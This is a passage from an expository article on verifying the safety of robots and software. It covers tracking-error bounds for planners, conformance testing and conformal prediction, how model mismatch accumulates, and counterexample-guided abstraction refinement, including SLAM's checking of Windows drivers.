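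This limit did not rule out the ten-variable quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, because its equations split into three independent groups of four, four and two variables. Its planning model is a point that moves at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and the wind can push the quadrotor at up to 0.1 m/s along each. The calculation by hand used the same limits and gave a bound of 0.12 m, but the reported bound is 0.9 m, more than seven times larger. It is larger because a quadrotor has to tilt and then accelerate while the planned point keeps moving, whereas the vehicle on the track could set its velocity directly.

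Herbert and colleagues had given a bound of 0.81 m for the same quadrotor when its tilt commands could not exceed 10 degrees. The later paper allows about 20 degrees. A quadrotor with the wider range could still use the old controller and get the old bound, so 0.9 m is probably not the tightest bound available, though it can still be correct.

For the eight-variable quadrotor, the value function did not settle within the 15 seconds that the calculation covered, so Chen and colleagues computed a bound that grows by a known amount over time. The vehicle capped at 0.4 m/s also has a growing bound. If its gap starts within 0.08 m, the gap is at most $0.08 + 0.2t$ meters after $t$ seconds, which is useful for a 3-second trip but too loose to help on an hour-long one. The growing bound let the quadrotor plan its first moves with a small margin. It finished its flight in 13.4 seconds, compared with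 14.6 seconds under a fixed bound, which had to be large enough for the whole period.

Other experiments have used the method on real hardware, around fixed obstacles and around walking people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the guarantee assumes perfect sensors and a tracking model that represents the vehicle perfectly. Solving the game also cannot show whether real-world disturbances stay within the assumed bound.

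### Approximate simulation functions

A second way to bound the error avoids solving a game. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) developed it for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. It too used a rough model to design the control and a precise one to represent the machine. *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation* (Pappas and Girard, 2009) set out the framework that later work builds on.

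In this approach the engineer looks for a *simulation function* $W$, a number calculated from the states of both models, and for an interface that turns each input of the rough model into an input for the real machine. Niu, Girard and Scarciotti (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems*, extend the framework beyond linear systems. Their conditions are essentially

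$$W \ge \alpha(\text{output gap}), \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} \le -\eta(W) + \gamma(\|v\|),$$

where $v$ is the rough model's input, and $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are increasing functions that equal zero at zero. Under the first condition, a small $W$ guarantees that the two outputs are close. Under the second, $W$ shrinks by itself, and only the rough model's input can push it up. Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, describe such functions as Lyapunov-like. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy.

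The vehicle on the track shows how the conditions produce a bound. Leave out the wind and take $W = (x-z)^2$. Then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -2kW - 2(x-z)v \;\le\; -kW + \frac{v^2}{k},$$

because $2|x-z||v|$ is never more than $k(x-z)^2 + v^2/k$. The right-hand side is negative whenever $W$ exceeds $v_{\max}^2/k^2$. A gap that starts within $v_{\max}/k = 0.1$ m therefore stays within it, in agreement with the earlier formula when $d_{\max} = 0$. The standard framework has no place for wind at all, as Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020) point out in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, which adds disturbances for linear systems.

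Checking two inequalities is much less work than filling a grid with 55 million points, but the resulting bound can be extremely loose. Niu and colleagues apply their method to an electronic converter that changes one voltage into another. The circuit has four variables, and its output should lie between −120 and 0 volts. A rough model with one variable steers it, and the formula limits the difference between their outputs to

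$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{0.26}} \times 12.35 \times 60 \approx 1453 \text{ volts}.$$

Two voltages in that range can't differ by more than 120, so this bound is vacuous and gives no reason to trust the controller. The controller did work well in the simulation, where the error was far smaller than the bound. Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to evaluating the formula at the rough model's least favorable state, where the model seldom stays for long, and to ignoring a correction in the interface that reduces the error.

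Niu and colleagues also consider requiring the rough model to be able to reproduce every output the real system can produce, which would make the rough model by itself an over-approximation of the system's outputs. They report that most of the literature leaves this requirement out, and they consider it less important than the error bound. That makes sense if the aim is safety, because the error bound already limits where the machine can go while it follows the plan. The extra requirement ensures that the planner does not overlook something useful the machine could do.

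### Cheaper bounds from polynomials

Finding the exact worst-case error takes a lot of computation, but a safety proof only needs a set that the error cannot leave, even if that set is larger than necessary. *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2018) searches for such a set directly. It looks for a function $V$ and a controller that makes $V$ decrease wherever $V = 1$, whatever the planner does. The error then always moves inward at the boundary of the set $V \le 1$, so it cannot leave the set.

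The difficulty is to check this at infinitely many points. Singh and colleagues turn each condition into a claim that some polynomial is never negative, and prove the claim by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares. The bound of 0.12 m has a short proof of this kind. Let $w = d - v$ be the combined push of the wind and the planner, so that $|w| \le 0.6$. The squared error $e^2$ shrinks at twice the rate $5e^2 - ew$, and

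$$5e^2 - ew = 2.5\left(e - \tfrac{w}{5}\right)^2 + 2.5\,(e^2 - 0.0144) + 0.1\,(0.36 - w^2).$$

The first term is a square, so it cannot be negative. The second is nonnegative when $|e| \ge 0.12$, and the third when $|w| \le 0.6$. So the error cannot grow once it reaches 0.12 m. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, even if it took a long time to find.

For more complicated vehicles, a computer finds the squares by solving a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimization problem. The search can fail even when a suitable bound exists, since some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. It can also return a set larger than the smallest possible one, but any bound it returns is still valid. Singh and colleagues accept a looser bound to handle larger systems, and they demonstrate the method on an eight-variable system that was too large for the Hamilton-Jacobi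 calculation. The method requires dynamics in polynomial form, and solving the optimization problem takes a lot of computation for large systems.

### Learned bounds

Neural networks can represent functions that polynomials cannot. Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, train one network to act as the controller and another to represent $V$, and fit an ellipsoid around the set $V \le 1$ to serve as the error bound. The results have to satisfy two conditions, for every planner input and every disturbance within the assumed limits:

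$$V(e) \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{dV}{dt} < 0, \qquad\qquad V(e) \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; e^{\top} E e \le 1,$$

where the matrix $E$ describes the ellipsoid. To leave the set $V \le 1$, an error would have to cross its boundary while $V$ was not falling, and the first condition rules that out. The second condition places the whole set inside the ellipsoid.

The first condition is stricter than it needs to be, since Singh and colleagues require $V$ to decrease only on the boundary itself. Li and colleagues chose the stricter version because it suits training, where randomly chosen errors almost never land exactly on the boundary but many land outside it.

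Training penalizes each sampled point that violates either condition, and it also penalizes large ellipsoids. A third penalty applies when the controller deviates from an expert, a conventional method that solves an optimization problem at every step. In a test with a model of a car, imitating the expert led to smaller tracking errors. The guarantee depends only on the two conditions, so a network produced in any other way would have the same guarantee if it met them.

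Low penalties on sampled points do not prove that the conditions hold between them. After each round of training, Li and colleagues therefore run an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a combination of error, planner input and disturbance that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and train again; otherwise, the procedure stops.

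If the solver finds no violation, it has still verified less than the theorem states. The theorem covers every possible error, while the solver searches only a region fixed in advance, and only up to its numerical precision. The restriction to a region need not affect safety. If the set $V \le 1$ and its boundary lie entirely within the region, an error that starts in the set cannot leave it without passing through points the solver has checked. The theorem also states that errors starting outside the set will shrink toward it, but the solver's result does not support this claim beyond the region.

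The procedure also stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns its latest networks even if the solver is still finding violations, so anyone who relies on the bound has to know how the last check ended. For the car model, Li and colleagues used fresh random samples to compare training with and without the solver, and they write that the solver "substantially reduces" the rate of violations. That is a weaker result than a completed check should give, which is no violations in the region it covered, apart from any too small for the solver to resolve.

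Li and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a simple four-variable car, the more detailed six-variable car, and the ten-variable quadrotor that Herbert and colleagues had used. The quadrotor followed its plan past obstacles that the software had enlarged by the learned bound, and its errors stayed within that bound. They have yet to test the method on real robots. The solver checks the networks against the tracking model's equations and the assumed limits on the wind, so its certificate can be no more accurate than those equations and limits.

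## When the detailed model is also wrong

For the vehicle on the straight track, the tracking-error bound of 0.12 m follows from the equations. The wind limit of 0.1 m/s does not, so someone has to find out how hard the wind blows where the vehicle will drive. The disturbance $d$ also has to cover more than wind. If a worn wheel or a slow motor makes the real vehicle depart from the equation $x' = -k(x-z)+d$, then $d$ is whatever velocity is left over:

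$$d = x' + k(x-z).$$

A tracking-error proof relates one model to another. Only the disturbance bound connects the more detailed model to a physical machine, and that bound is an empirical claim. An engineer can calculate $d$ at every moment from logs of the vehicle's position and velocity. One trustworthy value of 0.13 m/s would disprove the limit of 0.1 m/s, while a hundred hours of values below 0.1 m/s would make the limit more believable but not prove it.

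Engineers can't just choose a very generous limit, because the margin around every obstacle grows with it. The ten-variable quadrotor, with its margin of 0.9 m, already needs gaps at least 1.8 m wide. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) remark in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such limits are rarely easy to justify in advance. Limits that are too wide give loose results, while overly tight ones may leave no version of the model that fits the data.

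### Conformance testing

Engineers can check a model against a machine by testing whether the machine's recorded behavior stays inside the set of behaviors that the model predicts. A *test case* $m$ is a starting state together with a sequence of inputs. The model's *reachable set* $Y_k^{(m)}(\text{model})$ contains every output, such as a position reading, that the model could produce at time step $k$ under the disturbances it allows. The model is *reachset-conformant* if

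$$Y_k^{(m)}(\text{system}) \subseteq Y_k^{(m)}(\text{model}) \quad \text{for every test case } m \text{ and every step } k.$$

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety claims from the model to the system. It is sufficient for the same reason as with the robot and its disc. It is necessary because otherwise the system could produce an output that the model rules out. If that output is the hazard, a proof based on the model would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

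Nobody can compute the left-hand side for a physical robot. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) therefore replaces it with measurements and requires every recorded output to lie in the model's reachable set. A single output outside the set disproves containment, but no number of recordings can prove it, because there are infinitely many possible test cases and the same test case can give a different output when repeated.

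Passing the test also supports fewer claims than a simulation relation would. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum at rest that a small kick moves to $+a$ or $-a$. In the model, the pendulum is still in the same place one step later. The reachable set is $\{-a, a\}$ at both steps, so a recording that jumps from $a$ to $-a$ would pass the test even though the model can't produce it. This doesn't matter for the claim that the pendulum never swings beyond $a$. For a claim about the order of events, the engineer needs *trace conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce each whole recorded run.

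When a recording falls outside the model's predicted sets, the engineer can enlarge the disturbance limits until it fits. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff automate this with a linear program that finds limits for which the predicted sets stay small but still contain all the recordings. These limits fit the recorded extremes closely, so a new recording may fall outside the sets, just as the robot in the hall may go further on its next run than it did in a thousand test runs.

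Their method does, however, limit how often that will happen. Suppose the engineer adjusts $q$ limits to fit $n$ recorded runs. At most $q$ of the runs determine the answer, and removing any other run would change nothing. Now add one new run. It falls outside the fitted sets only if it would be one of the at most $q$ decisive runs among all $n+1$, and if the runs are independent draws from the same source, each is equally likely to be decisive. Therefore

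$$\Pr(\text{new run falls outside}) \;\le\; \frac{q}{n+1}.$$

For the pendulum, $q = 5$, so 500 runs give a probability of at most about 1 percent. This is an average over all the data sets the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky one could do worse. A second formula accounts for that risk. With 500 runs, it gives confidence above 99.9999 percent that the fitted model will contain at least 95 percent of future runs. Raising the 95 percent to 98 takes about 1,160 runs. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff repeated the fit 2,400 times in simulations with a pendulum 5 percent longer than the model assumed. In 5 of those fits, coverage fell below the level guaranteed at 99 percent confidence, compared with the maximum of 24 expected under the theory.

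These guarantees apply to future runs drawn from the same source as the recorded ones. If engineers recorded those runs in tests designed to stress the machine, the percentage may not hold in daily use. Coverage of 95 percent is also modest for a machine that makes a thousand runs a day, since 50 of them could leave the predicted sets, though those runs wouldn't necessarily hit anything.

A change to the machine can also make the old recordings unrepresentative. When the design of a car's brake system on a test bench changes, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues first widen the limits as a precaution, then refit them to measurements of the changed system. Until those measurements exist, the safety claim depends on someone's judgment that the limits were widened enough.

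### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a bound with a stated probability. Suppose an engineer has recorded the error of some predictor on 99 occasions and ranked the errors from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With a probability of at least 95 percent, it will be no larger than the 95th of the recorded errors. In general, for $n$ past errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the error with rank

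$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

*Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) notes that a finite bound needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ samples, which is 19 for a 95 percent bound and 9,999 for a 99.99 percent bound. With fewer samples, $r$ exceeds $n$ and the bound is infinite.

The ranking argument does not depend on how the predictor works, so it applies to neural networks too. It requires the past and future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calls this assumption mild. It is mild by the standards of statistical assumptions, but it fails when a robot moves from a dry floor to a wet one. The probability is also an average over situations, so a 95 percent bound might hold 99 percent of the time in an empty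 hall and much less often near a busy doorway.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, apply conformal prediction to a robot arm working beside a person. The arm may make a movement only if it can stop without entering any space the person could reach by then. The conventional way to find that space follows the ISO 13855 standard and assumes that any part of the body can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, which is the same coarse model as the speed-limited point in the hall. Thumm and colleagues instead train a network to predict the positions of 13 of the person's joints at 10 moments over the next 0.4 seconds. They draw a sphere around each predicted position and use conformal prediction to size the spheres so that each one contains the joint with 99.99 percent probability.

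The median volume of the resulting region was 7.6 times smaller than under the standard's model, so the robot has to stop less often. To estimate the danger, Thumm and colleagues collected the more than 400 predictions in which at least one joint had left its sphere and replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated moving robot. In 4 cases the system would have approved a movement that ended in contact. From this they calculate, with 99.999 percent confidence, a rate of at most $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in a million hours. When they skipped the calibration and used the network's own uncertainty estimates unchanged, the number of contacts rose from 4 to 24,722.

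The figure of one in a million hours holds for the test distribution, in which the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. Thumm and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for the certification level they are aiming for. They calibrated the spheres on recordings of one person and tested them on another, and the joints left their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000 instead of the guaranteed 1. The excess may be chance, or the two people may move differently, in which case their data are not exchangeable.

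Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because the standard assumes that this doesn't happen. The estimate therefore doesn't cover someone who stumbles toward the robot at 3 m/s. A separate monitor checks for unfamiliar camera images and movements, and when it finds one, the system reuses its earlier predictions. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the 99.99 percent doesn't cover those reused predictions. On the test data, the monitor caught only 2 of the 436 failures.

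### How small mismatches add up

Each of the 130 spheres in a prediction may miss its joint once in 10,000 times. The chance that at least one misses can therefore be as high as 130 in 10,000, or 1.3 percent, which matches the share of test predictions in which a joint left its sphere. Errors can add up over time in the same way.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) works out how fast this happens for controllers that learn by trial and error. These controllers need so much practice that engineers often train them on a reduced model. A reduced model of a quadrotor might let the controller set the tilt angle instantly, although the real drone takes time to tilt.

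They measure the mismatch by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

If the reduced model gives a 2 percent chance of drifting left at the next step and the full system gives 2.1 percent, the total variation between them is at least 0.001. Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest total variation at step $t$, over all states and commands, and let $D_t$ be the total variation between whole runs up to that step. Two runs can differ because they already differed before the step or because the step itself introduced a difference, so

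$$D_t \le D_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D_T \le \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T.$$

Total variation bounds the difference between two models in the probability of any event, including the vehicle leaving the safe area at some point. If each step contributes at most 0.001, 100 steps can raise the probability of failure by at most 0.1. A controller that fails in 2.5 percent of runs on the reduced model could therefore fail in up to 12.5 percent on the full system.

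Suppose the vehicle never skids off the track in the reduced model, but does so with probability 0.001 at each step in the full system. After 100 steps, the chance that it has skidded off is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5 percent. The simulated quadrotor updates its controls 20 times a second, so 100 steps take 5 seconds. After 50 seconds, the per-step probabilities sum to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

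The sum can stay small for longer if the mismatch shrinks. In the quadrotor's case, the mismatch comes from the gap between the commanded tilt and the actual tilt, and a low-level controller works to close that gap. Rabiei and colleagues assume that this controller reduces the expected gap by a factor $\alpha < 1$ at each step, and that each new command can widen it again in proportion to how much the command changed. Adding up the resulting geometric series gives

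$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta C),$$

where $\delta$ limits the failure probability on the reduced model, $e_0$ is the initial gap and $C$ limits the total change in the commands over the run. The constants $L$ and $\beta$ describe how strongly the tilt affects the motion and how strongly new commands disturb the tilt. The number of steps no longer appears, but a long flight with constant maneuvering will have a large $C$, so the bound can still become vacuous.

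In their simulation, the quadrotor had to reach a goal at the edge of the safe area, so any overshoot counted as a failure. They tried a range of settings for the low-level controller, with 100 starting conditions each. Failures occurred only where the controller was both slow and poorly damped. This supports the conclusion that better tracking preserves safety, but it doesn't test the formula. Their equations for the quadrotor contain no random noise, and without noise, two predictions that differ by a millimeter have a total variation of 1. The "full system" was also a simulation, so its own errors would add to the total error.

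### An experiment with reduced friction

Breaking one of a model's assumptions on purpose shows more directly what happens outside them. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, using a simulated race car on a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. A planner proposes steering and acceleration, and a *safety filter* changes the proposal as little as possible to keep the car safe. The filter relies on learned models of how the car moves and of which states are safe. To label each training state, they simulated 22 emergency maneuvers on the learned model of the car, and counted the state as safe if at least one maneuver avoided a collision for 1.5 seconds.

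Under the friction used in training, the planner crashed or left the track on 12 of 200 new layouts at 4 m/s without the filter and on none with it. Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.85 and 0.70 on 16 layouts, without changing any of the learned models.

| Friction coefficient | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached goal, planner alone | Reached goal, with filter |
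|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter helped even though its models were wrong, but Vamsi and colleagues caution that the safety difference at 0.70 only "approaches significance" ($p = 0.07$). If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time.

For the 200 layouts they had used a paired test, which counts only the layouts where the two outcomes differ. If they used it here too, the p-value of 0.07 corresponds to seven layouts in the filter's favor and one against, so the filter's single failure would have come on a layout that the planner alone got through safely. The same test gives 0.25 for the 3 against 0 result at the milder setting. Sixteen layouts are too few to show how much protection is left, and the experiment provides no guarantee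 for any friction below 1.0.

When the filter can't satisfy its learned safety condition within the limits of the steering and motor, it relaxes the condition slightly, and how often it does so may be a warning sign. It relaxed the condition on 0.16 percent of steps at the original friction, 1.4 percent at 0.85 and 1.0 percent at 0.70. An engineer watching this number would have noticed that something had changed, but not that the change to 0.70 was worse than the change to 0.85.

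### Gradual and sudden failure

Some guarantees weaken in proportion to the error in their assumptions. If the wind on the straight track reaches 0.2 m/s instead of 0.1, the tracking-error bound rises from 0.12 m to 0.14 m. An engineer who had left a few spare centimeters around each obstacle would still have a valid proof. *Stable Fiber-Koopman Residual Dynamics for Environment-Constrained Robust Control* (Pouladi, 2026) derives a bound of this type for a learned model of a car. At each step, the prediction error shrinks by a fixed factor and unmodeled effects add at most a fixed amount, so doubling that amount doubles the long-run bound. In Pouladi's simulations of changing friction and wind, the model received measurements of both, which the race car's filter did not have.

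Other guarantees fail completely once the error passes a threshold. The speed-limited version of the vehicle can move at no more than 0.4 m/s on its own and follows a plan that moves at 0.3 m/s. With wind of up to 0.1 m/s, it stays within 0.08 m of the plan forever. With a steady headwind of 0.15 m/s, it falls behind by another 3 m every minute, so its distance from the plan has no finite bound. Similarly, Rabiei and colleagues point out that a controller can satisfy a safety condition at every moment on the reduced model and still violate it on the full system. A controller that drives right up to the boundary, as theirs had to, has no room for even a small error.

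The race car provides two examples in which there was no clear warning. Vamsi and colleagues also tested a conventional filter that had been proven safe for a simplified car with no tire slip. The proof was correct for that car, but the simulated car's tires did slip, and its steering and motor lagged. At 4 m/s, the filter was unsafe on 70 of 200 layouts, while the planner with no filter was unsafe on 12.

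Vamsi and colleagues' own filter failed at 6 m/s. The front tires reached the limit of their grip, the predicted effect of steering on the distance to the wall changed sign, and the filter steered into the wall. The filter solves a small optimization problem at every control step, and they proved that a solution always exists within the limits of the steering and motor, however inaccurate the learned models are. An engineer who monitored only whether the filter was finding solutions would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

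## Refining a model that is too coarse

A model that leaves out tire slip can lead an engineer to certify a dangerous car as safe. A model that includes too much behavior can't cause that error, but it can produce a violation that never happens in the real system, which leaves the engineer without a proof. In the four-state system, splitting the merged state $B$ would remove such a false alarm. Nobody can split every merged state in a system with $10^{1300}$ states, so abstraction refinement uses the false alarms to find which ones need splitting.

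### The refinement loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this for hardware designs. Their method sorts the concrete states into groups, here called *blocks*, and treats each block as one coarse state. It then repeats four steps:

1. Check whether any run of the coarse model reaches a bad block. If none does, the concrete system is safe, and the loop stops.
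2. Otherwise, take one such coarse run and replay it on the concrete system.
3. If the concrete system can follow it to a bad state, report a real violation and stop.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Split the block that caused it so that this run disappears, and return to step 1.

One coarse run can stand for many concrete runs, so the replay follows all of them together. If the coarse run passes through blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_n$, the computer calculates

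$$S_1 = I \cap B_1, \qquad S_{i+1} = \mathrm{Post}(S_i) \cap B_{i+1},$$

where $I$ contains the starting states and $\mathrm{Post}(S)$ contains every state that can follow a state in $S$. If $S_{i+1}$ is empty, concrete runs get as far as block $B_i$ and then can't continue along the coarse run.

In an example from Clarke and colleagues, the third block contains states 7, 8 and 9. Concrete runs reach 9, but only 7 has a step into the fourth block, so the split must separate 7 from 9 to remove the spurious run. State 8 can go with either, because concrete runs don't reach it and it has no step into the fourth block. States like 8 make the best split hard to find. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new blocks is NP-hard, which in practice means too slow for large designs. Their program instead uses a quick rule that separates the states the replay reached from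 all the others in the block.

A violation that goes on forever can't be replayed in full, but a short replay can be enough to show that it is spurious. Suppose a traffic light changes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the claim is that it always turns red again. A model that merges green and yellow into a block called "go" has a run that stays in "go" forever. The block has two states, so a real run that spent three consecutive steps there would visit one of them twice and could repeat that circuit endlessly. The real light turns red after two steps, so the violation is spurious. Clarke and colleagues use block sizes in the same way to limit how long they have to follow a loop.

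### A counter that adds two

A counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, modulo 8. It is safe if it never reaches 5. The counter only takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, so it is safe, and the question is how much detail a coarse model needs to prove this.

Suppose the engineer starts with two blocks, 0–3 and 4–7. A block counts as bad if it contains the bad value, 5, so 4–7 is bad. The coarse model can reach that block because the counter steps from 2 to 4. The engineer replays the run, finds that the counter enters the block at 4, not 5, and splits 5 into its own block. The table shows the rest of the loop.

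| Blocks | A coarse run to 5 | Why it is spurious | Split off next |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0,1,2,3} {4,6,7} {5} | {0,1,2,3} → 5 | only 3 steps to 5, and the counter is at 0 | 3 |
| {0,1,2} {3} {4,6,7} {5} | {0,1,2} → 3 → 5 | only 1 steps to 3, and the counter is at 0 | 1 |
| {0,2} {1} {3} {4,6,7} {5} | {0,2} → {0,2} → {4,6,7} → 1 → 3 → 5 | only 7 steps to 1, and the counter is at 4 | 7 |
| {0,2} {1} {3} {4,6} {5} {7} | none | | |

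After four refinements, the model has six blocks and proves the claim. From {0,2} and {4,6}, the coarse model can reach only those same two blocks.

Suppose the engineer had instead started with the even numbers in one block and the odd numbers in the other. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, even when the value wraps from 6 to 0, so the coarse model never leaves the even block. Since 5 is in the odd block, the proof is finished without any refinement.

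Both starting models were equally detailed, with two blocks each, but only one made the right distinction. Automatic refinement can also do worse than it did in the table. If the engineer always replays the shortest coarse run and applies the quick rule from Clarke and colleagues, the counter takes five refinements and ends with seven blocks for eight states. The gap grows with the size of the counter. For a counter modulo 65,536, splitting off one odd value at a time takes 32,768 refinements, while the model that separates odd from even still has two blocks.

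A model that lacks some necessary distinctions may also make unnecessary ones. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2009) gives the example of a program that adds 1 to a number. One analysis records whether the number is zero, at most zero, at least zero or unknown. A simpler one records only whether it is at least zero or unknown. Both give the same information about the result of the addition, so the two extra categories contribute nothing. The paper shows how to remove such categories systematically and how to combine this with the refinement loop.

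### Why every round is sound, and when the loop ends

Merging states into blocks produces an over-approximation no matter how the engineer groups them, so a poor split wastes time but never produces a false proof. If the engineer stops refining partway through, the alarm remains unresolved, but the latest model is still sound.

The loop must end for a finite system, because each refinement adds at least one block and a system with $N$ states can't have more than $N$ blocks. A model that starts with $m$ blocks therefore needs at most $N - m$ refinements. If it reaches $N$ blocks, each block holds a single state and the coarse model is the same as the concrete system. The limit is six refinements for the modulo-8 counter. For a large chip, the limit is too large to reach in practice, so the loop is useful only if it stops long before reaching it.

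Clarke and colleagues applied the refinement loop to the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which had about 350 variables and on which two leading verification programs had failed. They started with 144 of the variables simplified, and after three refinements they found a bug that nobody had noticed. But Fujitsu's engineers had already shortened the design by hand from about 61,500 lines to 10,600. The loop compares its coarse models with the shortened design, so it can't show whether the shortening was sound.

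For an infinite system, the refinement loop may never end. For example, the counter might range over all integers without wrapping around, still starting at 0 and with 5 still bad. An engineer who splits off one value at a time removes 5, then 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on. Another odd number always shares a block with 0, so there is always another spurious run. Splitting the values into odd and even still proves at once that the counter never reaches 5.

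Many newer tools look for such distinctions by examining why a replay failed. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) explains the usual technique. When a coarse run is impossible, a solver can prove that its early steps contradict its later ones. From that proof, the solver derives a statement about the program's variables at the point between those steps. The statement is true after the early steps and incompatible with the later ones, and the tool uses it as a new distinction.

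For a counter $x$ that supposedly gets from 0 to 5 in one step, three such statements are "$x = 2$", "$x < 5$" and "$x$ is even". Each shows that $x$ can't reach 5 in one step. Only "$x$ is even" stays true forever. "$x = 2$" is false after two steps and "$x < 5$" after three, so neither excludes longer runs to 5. Rümmer notes that a refinement of this kind removes the violations of one length but may leave others, and that success depends strongly on which statement the solver happens to find.

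No strategy finds the right distinction for every program, because such a strategy would solve the halting problem. Individual infinite systems can still be easy. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to lists that can grow without limit. In every list, the last item has an arrow to itself as an end mark. The claim is that no item ever has both an end mark and an arrow to a next item. The first violation was real, because the description of the starting lists accidentally allowed an item with two end marks. After König and colleagues corrected the description, the next violation was spurious, and one refinement was enough to prove the claim for lists of every length. However, their program is slow and succeeds only on very small examples.

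### Checking Windows drivers

A device driver is a program that an operating system uses to control hardware, such as a printer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85 percent of system crashes in Windows XP to driver bugs. Some of these bugs arise because drivers have to follow complicated rules when they call Windows functions. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks drivers against these rules with a refinement engine called SLAM.

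*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) explains the method using the rule that a driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. A lock prevents two parts of a system from using the same data at once. The example driver acquires the lock if a number $x$ is positive, does some work that leaves $x$ unchanged, and releases the lock if $x$ is positive.

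SLAM's first coarse model has the same branches and loops as the driver but records only whether the driver holds the lock. It doesn't record $x$, so both branches are possible at each "if". One run of the model therefore skips the acquisition and then releases a lock that the driver doesn't hold. SLAM checks this run against the real code and finds that $x$ would have to be both positive and not positive. It then adds the fact "$x$ is positive" to the model. These two yes-or-no facts are enough to prove that the driver obeys the rule, so the model can omit the driver's other data.

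Ball, Levin and Rajamani report a test of the tool on 100 drivers and 80 rules, or 8,000 checks. The drivers had 450,000 lines of code, and the largest had about 30,000. The checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core computer, with a limit of 20 minutes each, and more than 97 percent of them ended in a proof or a reported bug. Microsoft also ran the tool on its own drivers while developing Windows 7, after all its other checking tools, and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

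About 10 percent of the bugs the method reported in drivers of an older type were false alarms, compared with 2 percent for a newer type. False alarms occur even though the method replays every violation, because the replay combines the driver's real code with handwritten stand-ins for the Windows functions it calls, and a stand-in may return a value that the real function never would.

Omitting real behavior from a stand-in would be a worse mistake than allowing too much. If a stand-in leaves out an error code that the real function can return, SLAM never examines what the driver does with that code, and its proof may be wrong. Ball, Levin and Rajamani write only that a stand-in should "ideally" be an over-approximation. They also acknowledge that SLAM can't handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory. SLAM works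 well on drivers partly because most of the rules concern the order of function calls, which a few yes-or-no facts can capture.

### Systems that involve chance

A counterexample to a claim about probability may have to be a set of runs rather than a single run. Suppose the claim is that a system fails in at most 10 percent of cases, and the coarse model has three failing runs with a probability of 5 percent each. No single run contradicts the claim, but together they add up to 15 percent. If the replay shows that one is impossible, the other two add up to exactly 10 percent, which the claim allows.

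*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) shows that even a set of runs is not always enough as a counterexample when choices alternate with chance, as when a controller picks an input and the wind then determines the outcome. For some claims about these systems, the counterexample has to be a small model that violates the claim by itself. Finding the smallest such model is impractical in general, but a fast algorithm can find one that would no longer violate the claim if any part were removed. To replay this counterexample, the computer checks whether the concrete system can simulate it while passing through the same blocks.

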